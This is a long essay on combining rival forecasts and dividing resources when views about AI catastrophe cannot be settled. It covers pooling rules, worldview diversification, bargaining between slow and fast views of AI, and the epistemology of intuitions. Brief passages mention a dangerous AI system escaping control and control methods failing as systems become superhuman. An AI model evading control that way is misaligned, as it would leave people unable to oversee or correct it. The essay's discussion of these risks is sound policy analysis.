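Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain why Bayesian model averaging works poorly when none of the models is true. As data accumulate, it puts nearly all the weight on whichever model is closest to the truth, even if that model is only slightly closer. Suppose two flawed models start with equal weight, and one typically gives each new observation a probability 10% higher than the other does. After 100 observations, the odds in its favour are about 14,000 to 1. Yao and colleagues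 prefer *stacking*, which chooses the weights so that the mixture best predicts data the models have not seen. This lets two flawed models with different strengths both keep some influence.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect that one of them is true. The same applies to a person's five perspectives on AI, but stacking needs observed outcomes to set the weights, and we have none for AI catastrophe.

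When people have only a set of probabilities to combine, they usually take the mean, the median or the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log odds. For example, five advisers might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 13% | 5% | 3.5% |
| The lowest falls to 0.0001% | 13% | 5% | 0.9% |
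| The highest rises to 99.99% | 23% | 5% | 18% |

If a precaution makes sense above a 10% risk, the original five forecasts justify it only under the mean. The median works most like Karnofsky's cap, because an adviser who is already above or below it cannot move it by becoming more extreme. As with shrinkage, making a tiny estimate even smaller hardly changes the mean, while nearly certain advisers strongly influence the geometric mean. But the geometric mean is less affected by forecasts near 50%. In tests of AI forecasting systems, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calculates that one failed run in five lowers a 95% forecast by about nine points under the mean, but only about four when averaging log odds.

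In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue that the right way to combine forecasts depends on how they are related. The mean is correct if exactly one of several accounts is true and nobody knows which. The geometric mean is correct if the forecasters are all reporting the same evidence. If they started from the same prior and then saw independent evidence, the observer should multiply their likelihood ratios. For the five advisers, that gives about 0.8% if they all started at 5%, and about 85% if they all started at 1%. In the second case, three of the five had found evidence that raised their estimates, and for one of them the odds rose by a factor of 99. Without knowing how the advisers reached their estimates, an observer could use the same five probabilities to support almost any conclusion.

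Forecasters disagree about the best default way to average probabilities. *Average probabilities, not log odds* points out that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the ordinary mean gives each a third. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* still recommends the geometric mean as a default because it did better than the mean and the median in two large tests. It recommends the mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and the median when badly calibrated outliers can't be removed. It also reports that the choice of weights for the forecasters matters much more than the choice of average. This is discouraging for forecasts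 of AI catastrophe, because the weights that worked best relied partly on track records.

### What a cap can throw away

Expected-value theory does not allow for a cap on a perspective's influence. If the chain of guesses has a 10% chance of being right, the foundation gives up a large expected benefit by ignoring how large the payoff would be. Robert Wiblin made this objection in a comment on the GiveWell post. Suppose a space charity already has top marks for scale when astronomers discover that the universe is 10²² times as large as anyone thought. The discovery would not change a cluster thinker's choice. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails where the stakes are highest, so it could do worse on average. Karnofsky replied that both styles only approximate ideal reasoning, and denied that cluster thinking gives up average performance.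 His examples of obviously irrational behaviour, such as the drunk person's, support him for some extreme arguments, but they don't show that the losses are small when an extreme argument is correct.

Two examples in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why it is hard to decide how much weight an outlier deserves. In the first, nine people put the chance that a lottery ticket will win at one in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain, so it seems best to ignore the tenth person. In the second, the question is whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate from the length of the sequence and again say one in 100 million. The tenth looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says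 one in ten. The numbers are the same, but this time the outlier is right. No rule that uses only the numbers can handle both cases, so an observer has to ask why the outlier disagrees.

Beckstead argued that even a vague way in which not acting could cause a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh the objections that acting would be weird, rude and against company policy, though those objections may all be robust. Karnofsky replied that robustness limits how much weight a perspective can get but doesn't determine it. An extraordinarily uncertain argument can matter only a little, but a moderately certain one can matter a lot if the stakes are very high. This is a reasonable reply, but people who disagree about AI will then disagree about whether the case for catastrophe is moderately or extraordinarily uncertain.

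The level of the cap is also arbitrary. If the foundation had capped each perspective at three points instead of one, the project would have won. The result changes at a cap of about 2.1 points, or a factor of roughly 126, and the method gives no reason to set the cap above or below that.

Sometimes a ratio is extreme simply because the two causes were measured differently, which can be fixed without a cap. Carl Shulman, another commenter, suspected that people often compare the greatest possible benefit of one cause with only the direct benefit of another. The foundation, for example, may have counted the AI project's effect on all future generations but only the malaria charity's effect on children alive today. Calculating both the same way could shrink the ratio a great deal before anyone has to decide how much to trust it.

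### Counting the same perspective twice

Cotton-Barratt pointed out that nobody can say exactly where one model ends and another begins. If an analyst has models A and B and then adds a slight variation on A, the combined answer moves toward A, although the analyst has learned almost nothing. Karnofsky agreed that his simple formula wrongly assumes independence, and suggested tracking how correlated the models' errors are.

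Counting versions of the same perspective separately can defeat a cap, because the cap limits each version but not their combined weight. If the foundation adds two more versions of its extinction calculation, each with the same weight as the original, the capped vote goes from −0.11 to slightly positive and the project wins. The foundation could have the three versions share the original 10%. It should also ask whether "record of similar projects" and "quality of the organisation" are separate perspectives or one unfavourable impression counted twice.

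Choosing perspectives and weights takes intuition, which gives a person many chances to reach the answer they wanted. Helen Toner, commenting on the GiveWell post, noted that someone who weighs many perspectives but can name only one looks a lot like someone who is rationalising and produces a new argument whenever an old one fails. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes each for the other. Beckstead also worried about his own rationalising. A person who loses one of ten arguments can feel unaffected because nine remain, so he recommended re-examining the others whenever one is seriously weakened. As with reference classes, it also helps to write down the perspectives and weights before working out what they imply.

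### When error matters more than precision

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the clearest reason not to rely on a single model. An argument that puts a risk at one in a billion really gives the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *A* means that it is sound and *X* that the catastrophe happens, then

P(*X*) = P(*X*, given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*, given not *A*) × P(not *A*)

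Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the original figure. This flaw rate is probably optimistic, since an analysis cited by Ord and colleagues implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received close scrutiny.

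The same correction matters for AI when someone's estimate is close to zero or one. Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers to Joseph Carlsmith's six premises gave a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the premises miss something important, and the risk is 5% if they do, the overall risk is about 0.7%, and most of it comes from the possible mistake. With the same assumptions, an estimate of 99.99% falls to about 90%, and an estimate of 5% does not change. A second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first one's, because the two are then less likely to fail together.

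This supports using several perspectives, but it doesn't by itself justify a cap. Even if the foundation's chain of guesses is 90% likely to be worthless, a project estimated to do 1,000 times as much good as the charity still has 100 times its expected benefit. To defend the cap, the foundation must also doubt the figure of 1,000. That figure might depend on a one in ten million chance that the project prevents extinction, and nobody could tell that chance apart from one in ten billion, at which the project would be no better than the charity. Averaging the two possibilities would still heavily favour the project, unless the foundation has reason to think such guesses are usually far too high. The optimizer's curse often provides that reason.

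A foundation can check this by varying each input over the range that informed people would accept. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes a similar practice of adjusting key inputs sceptically and testing how much the result depends on them. A cap would discard real information if the project stays far ahead of the charity throughout, but little if that lead disappears when one unmeasured input changes.

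This test often gives different results for the risk from AI and for the value of a project meant to reduce it. Critics sometimes compare concern about AI to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for money and promises a benefit so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth paying for. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A government deciding whether to prepare for a risk of about 5% therefore doesn't need an astronomical payoff to justify acting, and has little reason to cap the warning's influence. The foundation has a better reason to cap its thousandfold figure, because that figure also depends on how much one project can change.

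## Dividing resources when rival views cannot be settled

Capping the thousandfold figure changed which project the foundation chose, but the foundation still gave all its money to one project. A funder with more money can practice *worldview diversification*, which means splitting resources among several plausible outlooks instead of acting only on the best-supported one. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, adopted this policy in 2016 and still follows it.

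Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification*, uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, moral values or methods of reasoning, and it is often hard to tell which matters most. Someone may refuse to fund work on AI risk because they expect AI to progress slowly, because they care most about people alive today, or because they distrust long speculative arguments.

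Karnofsky's main example compares saving human lives with campaigning against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns could provide the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year counts as much as a person's, 100 times as much if it counts for 1%, and none if hens don't matter. Very few values in between make the two causes roughly equal, so a funder that backed only its best guess would put everything into one of them.

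In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing the organisation's money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. A more plausible worldview would get more money, as would one with more at stake if it were right. Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its money to improving the long-term future, including by reducing risks from AI, and about 10% to "straightforward charity" that needs no speculative argument. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, currently works with four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. According to its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, it generally sets shares by how credible it finds each worldview and has no precise formula.

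### Why not back the most promising view alone

A charity that fails to do good with a grant does not go bankrupt, so it has less reason than an investor to spread its risks. If one worldview seems 10,000 times as good as the others, it is the best bet even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Karnofsky accepts this attitude to risk, but he doubts that plausible worldviews differ by so much, for reasons like those behind cluster thinking.

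If the differences are smaller, diminishing returns can favour a split. Karnofsky guesses that in fields such as AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. In a footnote to *Worldview Diversification*, he imagines ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. An equal split does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving everything to the best does 2 × 5 = 10. The split does less good if the best is more than nine times as good as each of the others, so this argument fails for anyone who takes a thousandfold difference literally.

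Splitting looks better when the estimates contain mistakes. If one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worthless, the split achieves at least 1,008 units, while the concentrated bet achieves about 208 on average. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* describes a simulation in which dividing money in proportion to the best guess of each cause's value came closer to the ideal allocation than two more formal rules did. Both results depend on having some estimate of each cause's value.

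Dividing the money also helps a funder learn. A foundation that works only on AI risk might never see a clear success, even if all its grants were wise. With ten very different causes, it can expect a few successes, and having none would suggest poor judgement. Karnofsky admits that ten causes are still few, and that the same people choose them all.

*Option value* is the benefit of being able to change course later. A funder that already has staff and contacts in a field can expand there quickly if its views change. Funders do change their views, and *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) includes AI risk as one example.

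In his argument from fairness, Karnofsky treats worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should share it, up to the point of diminishing returns. By the earlier figures, the rich person would lose only half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

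The argument Coefficient Giving now considers most compelling is a related one, that some values have no common scale. Suppose a hen is equally likely to count for 1% of a person or for nothing. If we measure in human lives, a hen is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping hens is the better choice when it is cheap enough. If we measure in hens, a person is worth 100 hens on one view and infinitely many on the other, so the average is infinite and helping people is always better. The answer depends on the unit, and nobody has a neutral way to choose one.

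These last two arguments apply better to disputes about hens than to disputes about AI timelines. If two people disagree about whether AI will automate research by 2030, they disagree about a fact, and fairness does not require anyone to fund a factual mistake. The arguments from diminishing returns, learning and option value still apply. Disputes about AI often involve values too, such as how much future generations count, and the fairness argument then regains some force.

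### Two views of AI and one budget

Suppose a fund has $100 million to spend on AI. On the *slow view*, AI will spread gradually, like electricity, and the concerns are misuse and lost jobs. The *fast view* resembles that of the AI Futures Project, whose *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years. The fund gives the slow view 60% credence and the fast view 40%. It can choose five of eight projects, each costing $20 million. The scores are invented. They cannot be added across columns because each view has its own scale.

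| Project | Slow view | Fast view |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 10 | 0 |
| Tracking how criminals use AI | 9 | 0 |
| AI tools for small businesses | 8 | 0 |
| Research on aligning superhuman AI | 0 | 10 |
| Protecting AI models from theft | 0 | 9 |
| Plans for an emergency shutdown | 0 | 8 |
| Defences for hospitals and power grids | 7 | 6 |
| Independent testing of AI systems | 6 | 7 |

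If each view gets a budget in proportion to its credence, the slow side funds its three favourite projects and the fast side funds its two. Neither funds hospital defences or independent testing, because each prefers other projects.

They can do better by bargaining. The slow side gives up the tools for small businesses and the fast side gives up protection from theft, the projects each values least among those it would have funded. The $40 million saved pays for the hospital defences and the testing, which are worth 13 points to each side. The slow side gives up 8 points and the fast side gives up 9, so both gain.

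| Allocation | Slow view's total | Fast view's total | Bargaining score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the slow view | 40 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Everything to the fast view | 13 | 40 | 20.4 |
| Separate budgets, 60% and 40% | 27 | 19 | 23.5 |
| Bargain | 32 | 23 | 28.0 |

A funder who believed that one point on the fast view's scale was worth a thousand on the slow view's would choose the second row, even with only 40% credence in the fast view. A funder who followed the more credible view would choose the first row.

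The last column uses a formula from economics. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have suggested treating rival moral theories as delegates to an imaginary parliament, an idea that *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) develops. In an earlier draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the parliament's debate with the *Nash bargaining solution*, which chooses the option with the highest value of

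(slow view's gain)^0.6 × (fast view's gain)^0.4

The exponents are the credences. Each gain is measured from the *disagreement point*, the outcome if the sides make no deal. The table assumes that without a deal the fund spends nothing.

That assumption matters because the negotiators are imaginary, so nobody can observe what they would do if talks failed. If the more credible view got the whole budget when talks failed, the slow side would start with 40 points, the most it can ever have, and would refuse to trade. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several possible disagreement points but don't find one that is clearly right. They tentatively prefer a version of maximising expected value to bargaining.

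### Trades, counting and credences

Fixed budgets can also waste money over time. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, considers a funder that keeps each cause's budget the same every year. Suppose an extra million dollars in the first year would do 6 units of good for the fast side and 2 for the slow side, each by its own measure. In the second year, these figures are reversed. If the slow side lends the fast side a million in the first year and gets it back in the second, each side gains 6 units and gives up 2. The research organisation Rethink Priorities similarly worries that budgets set by cause become outdated as the best remaining projects change.

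Allowing loans would fix this problem. The two sides could also bet on their disagreement. The slow side might give the fast side $10 million now in return for $20 million in ten years if AI has not automated AI research by then. The slow side expects to be repaid, while the fast side wants the money immediately and doubts it will owe anything. Karnofsky's 2018 update includes a comparable deal, in which long-term work gets more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turns out to be above an agreed level and less if it is below another. Someone has to enforce such promises, which is easier inside one foundation than between rival organisations.

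Sempere regards trading as a patch, because negotiated exchange rates would depend on arbitrary things such as which side is more stubborn. He would prefer funders to estimate the relative value of different causes directly, but he concedes that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative long-term work. For AI, his alternative therefore requires funders to make the comparison they divided their money to avoid. A loan only requires each side to compare its own opportunities in different years.

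Splitting resources can be useless if the two sides work against each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor torn between wanting more births and wanting fewer. If she divides her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out, although malaria nets would be better than nothing under both of her moral theories. An AI fund would make the same mistake if it paid one group to campaign for the open release of powerful models and another for a ban. If the two sides bargained, they would direct the money to something they both want, such as independent testing.

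Equal shares also depend on how a funder counts worldviews. In 2018 Karnofsky combined two questions, whether the long-term future matters most and whether animals count, which gives four worldviews. Two of them focus on the long term, so an equal split would give long-term work half the money. But he thought those two would lead to funding almost the same projects and could be treated as one, and an equal split among the resulting three would give long-term work only a third. Weighting by credence avoids this, because a merged worldview gets the combined credence of its parts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula has the same property, since *x*ᵃ × *x*ᵇ = *x*ᵃ⁺ᵇ.

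Weighting by credence requires credences, but nobody has a validated way to get them for AI. The best reply is that dividing a budget requires only rough ones. If the fund's credence in the slow view falls from 51% to 49%, a rule that funds only the more credible view moves all $100 million, while proportional budgets move $2 million. The bargaining formula picks the same five projects for any credence in the slow view from just over 50% to about 72%, as long as the fund pays only for whole projects and spends nothing without a deal. But people who give the fast view 1% will still want a very different budget from people who give it 50%.

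### Policies that both sides can accept

Governments also have to act without knowing which view is right, often by setting rules rather than budgets. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that compromise is unlikely to work, because some measures reduce one danger by increasing another. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to a flaw in one company's model. Releasing models openly would spread power and help defenders, but it might allow a dangerous system to escape control.

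Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. These include early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government, and support for institutions such as the free press. They also advise governments to promote competition and open models, cautiously and while staying ready to change course, although they accept that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That advice does not meet their own standard, because someone who expects rapid progress would not call it harmless.

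In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor asked for policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader had noticed a similar imbalance there and asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. Requiring both would rule out some restrictions on AI and some ways of spreading it.

People with rival views of AI agree on more policies than their public argument suggests. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They also agreed that governments should watch for any company whose AI is improving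 rapidly in secret.

The agreed measures may still not be enough. *AI 2027* predicts that methods of controlling AI will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, unless someone has solved alignment, so on its view the shared list is only a start. Agreement has also led to little action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan observed that the US federal government had taken no concrete steps even on transparency and auditing. They blame a political system in which many people can block a law, which makes restrictions that the president can impose alone look more attractive.

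### Scenarios and triggers

In their RAND report on forecasting artificial general intelligence, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments treat forecasts as scenarios. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because the war is plausible and would have serious consequences. Governments could likewise prepare both for AI that automates most work by 2030 and for AI that takes until 2050 to do so.

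Some preparations, such as developing the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, are worth making whether powerful AI is close or far off. Others depend on the timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if powerful AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if there is time to respond. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions and decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. One example is an AI system that can complete weeks-long software projects without help.

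The evidence that should trigger a measure depends on the danger. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures should depend on what models can do in tests before release. Help for displaced workers can wait for evidence of lost jobs, but the programmes to deliver that help take years to set up, so governments have to build them beforehand.

Sarma and colleagues do not want the triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, without much change in policy, and they doubt that anyone can specify the right threshold or response far in advance. Their caution is sensible, but a trigger that leads only to a review is easy to ignore. A stronger version would require a named official to publish a decision within a fixed time, without dictating the decision. Governments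 would also need access to the evidence, because AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI has automated, and competition gives them reasons to keep the results private.

A government cannot work out from scenarios how much to spend on each possibility. If every plausible disaster deserves preparation, there is no obvious place to stop, and Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. To choose between scenarios, a government still has to judge roughly how probable each one is. The approach may also take too long. On the shortest timelines that Sarma and colleagues consider credible, many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time.

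### When a choice cannot be split

A government that must decide whether to allow a particular training run cannot give 60% of the decision to one view and 40% to the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that proportional division gives no recommendation in such cases. The bargaining formula does give one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that with only two options, and each side's worst outcome as the disagreement point, it recommends a lottery weighted by credence. With our fund's credences, the run would have a 60% chance of approval. Few people would want a government to draw lots over something that might kill everyone.

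A third option can sometimes make the bargain work. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, each side gets 1 from its favourite option and 0 from its rival's, while a third option gives both 0.7. The formula then picks the third option for any credence between 30% and 70%. For a training run, the third option might be to let the company proceed with outside evaluators on site who can stop it. But if the slow side thought the delays would ruin the project, and the fast side thought the evaluators would miss the danger, each might value this option at only 0.4. Neither would then accept it, because an even lottery between their favourites would give each side 0.5 on average.

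The two sides could instead trade across decisions. The slow side might get its training run in return for accepting strict security rules on every later one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the formula can give different answers depending on whether the sides bargain over all their decisions together or one at a time, and trades like this require bargaining over them together. But the fast side would accept such a deal only if it expected to be around to benefit, and no promise about later runs can compensate it if it thinks this run could end human control.

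## Whether discounting every unvalidated intuition leaves anything to judge with

Dividing a budget between views of AI requires credences in those views, and nobody has a validated way to choose them. Every other method has the same problem. Shrinkage needs a weight and a baseline, a rule that adds up cues needs the direction of each cue, and an explicit model needs a structure. Someone could therefore object that strict distrust of unvalidated intuitions leaves no basis for judging anything about the long run:

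1. Every method for correcting an intuition requires further judgements, such as which reference class to use or how much weight to give the intuition.
2. On long-run questions about AI, nobody has checked these further judgements against outcomes either.
3. A rule that gives unvalidated judgements no weight therefore gives no weight to the judgements that people need in order to apply it.
4. Anyone who follows the rule consistently can neither correct an intuition about AI nor put anything in its place.

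Following the rule would also mean discounting the decision to adopt it for long-run forecasts. That decision is itself an unvalidated judgement, because nobody has compared the long-run forecasts of people who ignore unvalidated intuitions with those of people who don't.

Rules about disagreement can fail in a similar way. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, considers the view that people should move towards the opinion of a trusted adviser who has the same evidence and disagrees. If the adviser rejects that view, anyone following it must become less confident in it, and so gets incoherent advice about whether to keep yielding. Elga concludes that the view is wrong as it stands but defensible if it exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. A rule against unvalidated judgements could also exempt itself, but its supporters would have to explain why it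 deserves an exemption when an engineer's alarm does not.

### Why people cannot do without some unchecked judgements

The philosopher George Bealer makes an argument of this kind in Bealer and Strawson's *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, against the principle that only experience and observation count as evidence. To apply the principle, people must decide what counts as an observation, an explanation or a simple theory, and Bealer argues that they decide by intuition. If those intuitions are unreliable, so is any theory built with them. If they are reliable, our intuition that intuitions are evidence should be reliable for the same reason, and the principle is false.

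Someone with unreliable starting points could not correct them by collecting more observations. A person with astigmatism can discover that they misjudge shapes, because their other senses and their judgements of colour are mostly accurate. If nearly all their observations were wrong but happened to be consistent with each other, they would have no way to discover the errors. Bealer thinks that mistakes about what counts as evidence or as a good explanation are even harder to correct.

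The second half of Bealer's dilemma is weaker, because people can be reliable about what counts as an observation without being reliable about what counts as evidence. Kahneman and Klein found that experts' skill is often patchy in this way. Bealer's argument also gives little direct support to forecasts about AI. He uses "intuition" to mean the experience of just seeing that something must be so, as when a law of logic suddenly becomes obvious. He excludes hunches, such as a feeling that a coin is in someone's left hand. The feeling that AI will kill everyone, or that it won't, is much more like a hunch.

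Huemer (2007), in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, argues that whenever something seems true to a person, that person has at least some justification for believing it, unless they also have a *defeater*, such as evidence that the impression is misleading. He argues that rejecting this principle is self-defeating. Almost all our beliefs rest on how things seem to us, and a belief is unjustified if it rests on something that provides no justification. For example, someone who accepts evolution only because a tarot reader endorsed it has an unjustified belief, even if they have also heard the scientific arguments. So if seeming true provides no justification, a person who rejects Huemer's principle because it seems wrong is unjustified in rejecting it.

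On this principle, a person to whom AI seems likely to end badly starts with some justification for that view, and a person to whom the idea seems absurd starts with some for rejecting it. The principle does not settle how much justification either has. It also allows a lot of discounting. Huemer accepts that we should usually distrust careless impressions, because we know that carelessness leads to mistakes. The surveys in which rewording a question moved the forecast by decades are a similar reason for at least some distrust of the intuitions behind those forecasts.

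The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* lists "tainted sources" among the standard objections to that view. AI might seem safe to someone only because they own shares in an AI company. It is hard to see why that impression should justify anything, even for the shareholder.

Huemer asks anyone who trusts some appearances and not others to identify a relevant difference between them. A record of outcomes is a plausible difference. It separates the neonatal nurses from the young Kahneman, although both felt certain. But we cannot demand such a record for everything, as Alston shows in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) with the example of a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. To check someone's belief that the bird is there, we look for ourselves or look at a photograph, and either way we rely on eyesight to test eyesight.

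Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that same source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly all basic, but that we can still trust them. Someone who sees a goldfinch can be justified in believing it is there without first proving that eyesight is reliable, and can then use many such beliefs as evidence that it is. This argument will not persuade anyone who truly doubts their eyes. Anyone who insists on defending every premise will end up arguing in a circle, but Alston thinks beliefs can be justified without such a complete defense.

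His argument gives more support for trusting the tools of validation than for trusting intuitions about AI. Kahneman had to trust his eyes to read the officer school's statistics, but not his impressions of the candidates. Forecasts about AI are not a basic source either, because people can check them by waiting. Long delays make this difficult, and extinction would make it impossible, but neither obstacle creates the unavoidable circularity of having to trust a source in order to check it.

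### What remains when people set a dispute aside

When two people disagree about AI, neither can fairly reason, "I am right about this, so the other person must be a poor judge." Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, discusses a principle that rules this out because it requires people to set aside the disputed belief and their reasons for it when they assess someone who disagrees with them.

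Two diners who split a bill and get $43 and $49 can easily judge who is more reliable, since they can compare their past accuracy at arithmetic. This is much harder with someone who expects the world to end tomorrow because a clairvoyant saw it in the tea leaves. That person also disagrees with us about what counts as evidence, so we have to set aside our views on evidence as well as on the original question. Vavova argues that the deeper a disagreement goes, the less we have left to judge who is more reliable.

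Some disputes about AI involve more disagreements than others. If Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy set aside only the question of catastrophe, they can still compare their past predictions about what AI systems would be able to do. They may have almost nothing left to compare themselves by if they also disagree about whether such predictions matter, how far to trust theoretical arguments, and what today's systems demonstrate.

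Vavova considers two rules for such cases. Under the first, people must move towards the other person's view unless they have good independent reason to think themselves more likely to be right. Under the second, they must move only if they have good independent reason to think the other person at least as likely to be right. If LeCun and Yampolskiy share too little common ground to have either kind of reason, the first rule requires both to move and the second requires neither to.

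Vavova prefers the second rule. Under the first, we would have to abandon all our beliefs if we met someone who disagreed with us about everything, even though we had learned of no particular mistake. This is a good reason to reject the first rule, but the second lets people in the deepest disputes keep their views, including whoever is wrong. It is also little use to a minister who has no firm view of AI and must decide which side to believe.

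Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* applies related reasoning to the argument that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken because evolution shaped them to help us survive and reproduce. That follows only if true moral beliefs differ from the ones that help us survive and reproduce, and nobody can tell whether they do without relying on some moral beliefs. Evolution shaped our beliefs about tigers and cliffs in the same way, and those are mostly true because false ones got people killed. Vavova concludes that we cannot learn that we are probably mistaken about a subject without assuming something about it.

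Some critics complain that AI safety attracts anxious people. If it does, the alarm of people in the field may be almost no evidence either way about how dangerous AI is. To conclude that they exaggerate, a critic needs an independent view of the danger, or of how anxious people have judged other risks.

### The case for checking first

These arguments show that everyone must rely on some unchecked judgements, but not that any particular judgement about AI deserves trust. In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (1998), the philosopher Robert Cummins compares intuitions with scientific instruments, and he thinks we need to check them before we trust them. We can check a telescope by pointing it at a distant mountain, then walking there to see whether the image was accurate. Philosophers can check an intuition like this only if they have another way to learn the answer, and then they no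 longer need the intuition. Irikefe, who argues against this worry, describes it as the concern that without such a check, we cannot rule out that our own mental quirks have deeply distorted the theories we build on intuitions.

A telescope that has proved accurate on mountains can still be useful for looking at the moon, where nobody can walk, but its users have to assume that light from both behaves the same way. Forecasters have now checked many predictions about AI benchmark scores, but to rely on those results for predictions about extinction, they must assume that the same skill works for both. Astronomers could test their assumption by studying light, but forecasters have no extinction outcomes with which to test theirs.

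Cummins also explains that prediction matters so much because a verified prediction seems to show that a theory has found a general pattern in particular observations. Richard Ngo wanted this kind of evidence when he asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what his theory of goal-directed reasoning had predicted.

Jonathan Weinberg, another critic of philosophers' intuitions, makes a narrower demand. He recognises that many complaints about intuition apply equally to perception, which is also fallible and which nobody can defend without circular reasoning. According to *Some hope for intuitions* (2010), a reply to Weinberg, he distinguishes the two by whether people can detect and correct a source's errors, and calls a source "hopeful" if they can. Eyesight is hopeful because we can touch what we see, look again from another angle, learn that fog misleads us, and explain through optics how vision works.

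Intuitions about extinction do badly by that standard, because we have no second source to compare them with. Surveys have shown that the wording of a question changes the answers, but not which wording produces the right ones. An engineer's intuition about next month's training run and forecasts of coding ability do much better, because we soon find out whether they were right.

Weinberg's *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy* argues that philosophers need scientific methods to find their own biases, but it does not require them to certify every intuition before using it. His demand is therefore harder to dismiss as impossible than Cummins's. *Some hope for intuitions* nevertheless argues that a source can provide evidence even if we cannot detect its errors.

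Experts' alarm is evidence of danger if they are more likely to be alarmed when the danger is real than when it isn't, even if no one can measure this likelihood ratio. But an observer who can't detect the experts' errors doesn't know whether the ratio is 1.06 or 20. Weinberg's test is therefore a better guide to how much weight an intuition should get than to whether it is evidence at all.

### How far the no-basis objection reaches

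The objection defeats a rule that gives unvalidated judgements no weight, but not one that gives them low weight. Even calibrationists, who want confidence to match expected reliability, don't ask people to ignore unreliable judgements entirely. A forecaster can also discount the judgements they used to decide on the discount.

Suppose the baseline probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, someone's intuitive estimate is 11%, and the forecaster gives the intuition a weight of 0.3. The weighted average is 4%. The forecaster then doubts the weight and decides that 0.1 is equally plausible. The average weight is 0.2, and the estimate falls to 3%. The forecaster then doubts that the two weights are equally plausible and favours 0.3 by 60 to 40, which raises the estimate to 3.2%. The second doubt changes the estimate by less than the first, so in this example the forecaster can stop after two rounds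 without having validated anything.

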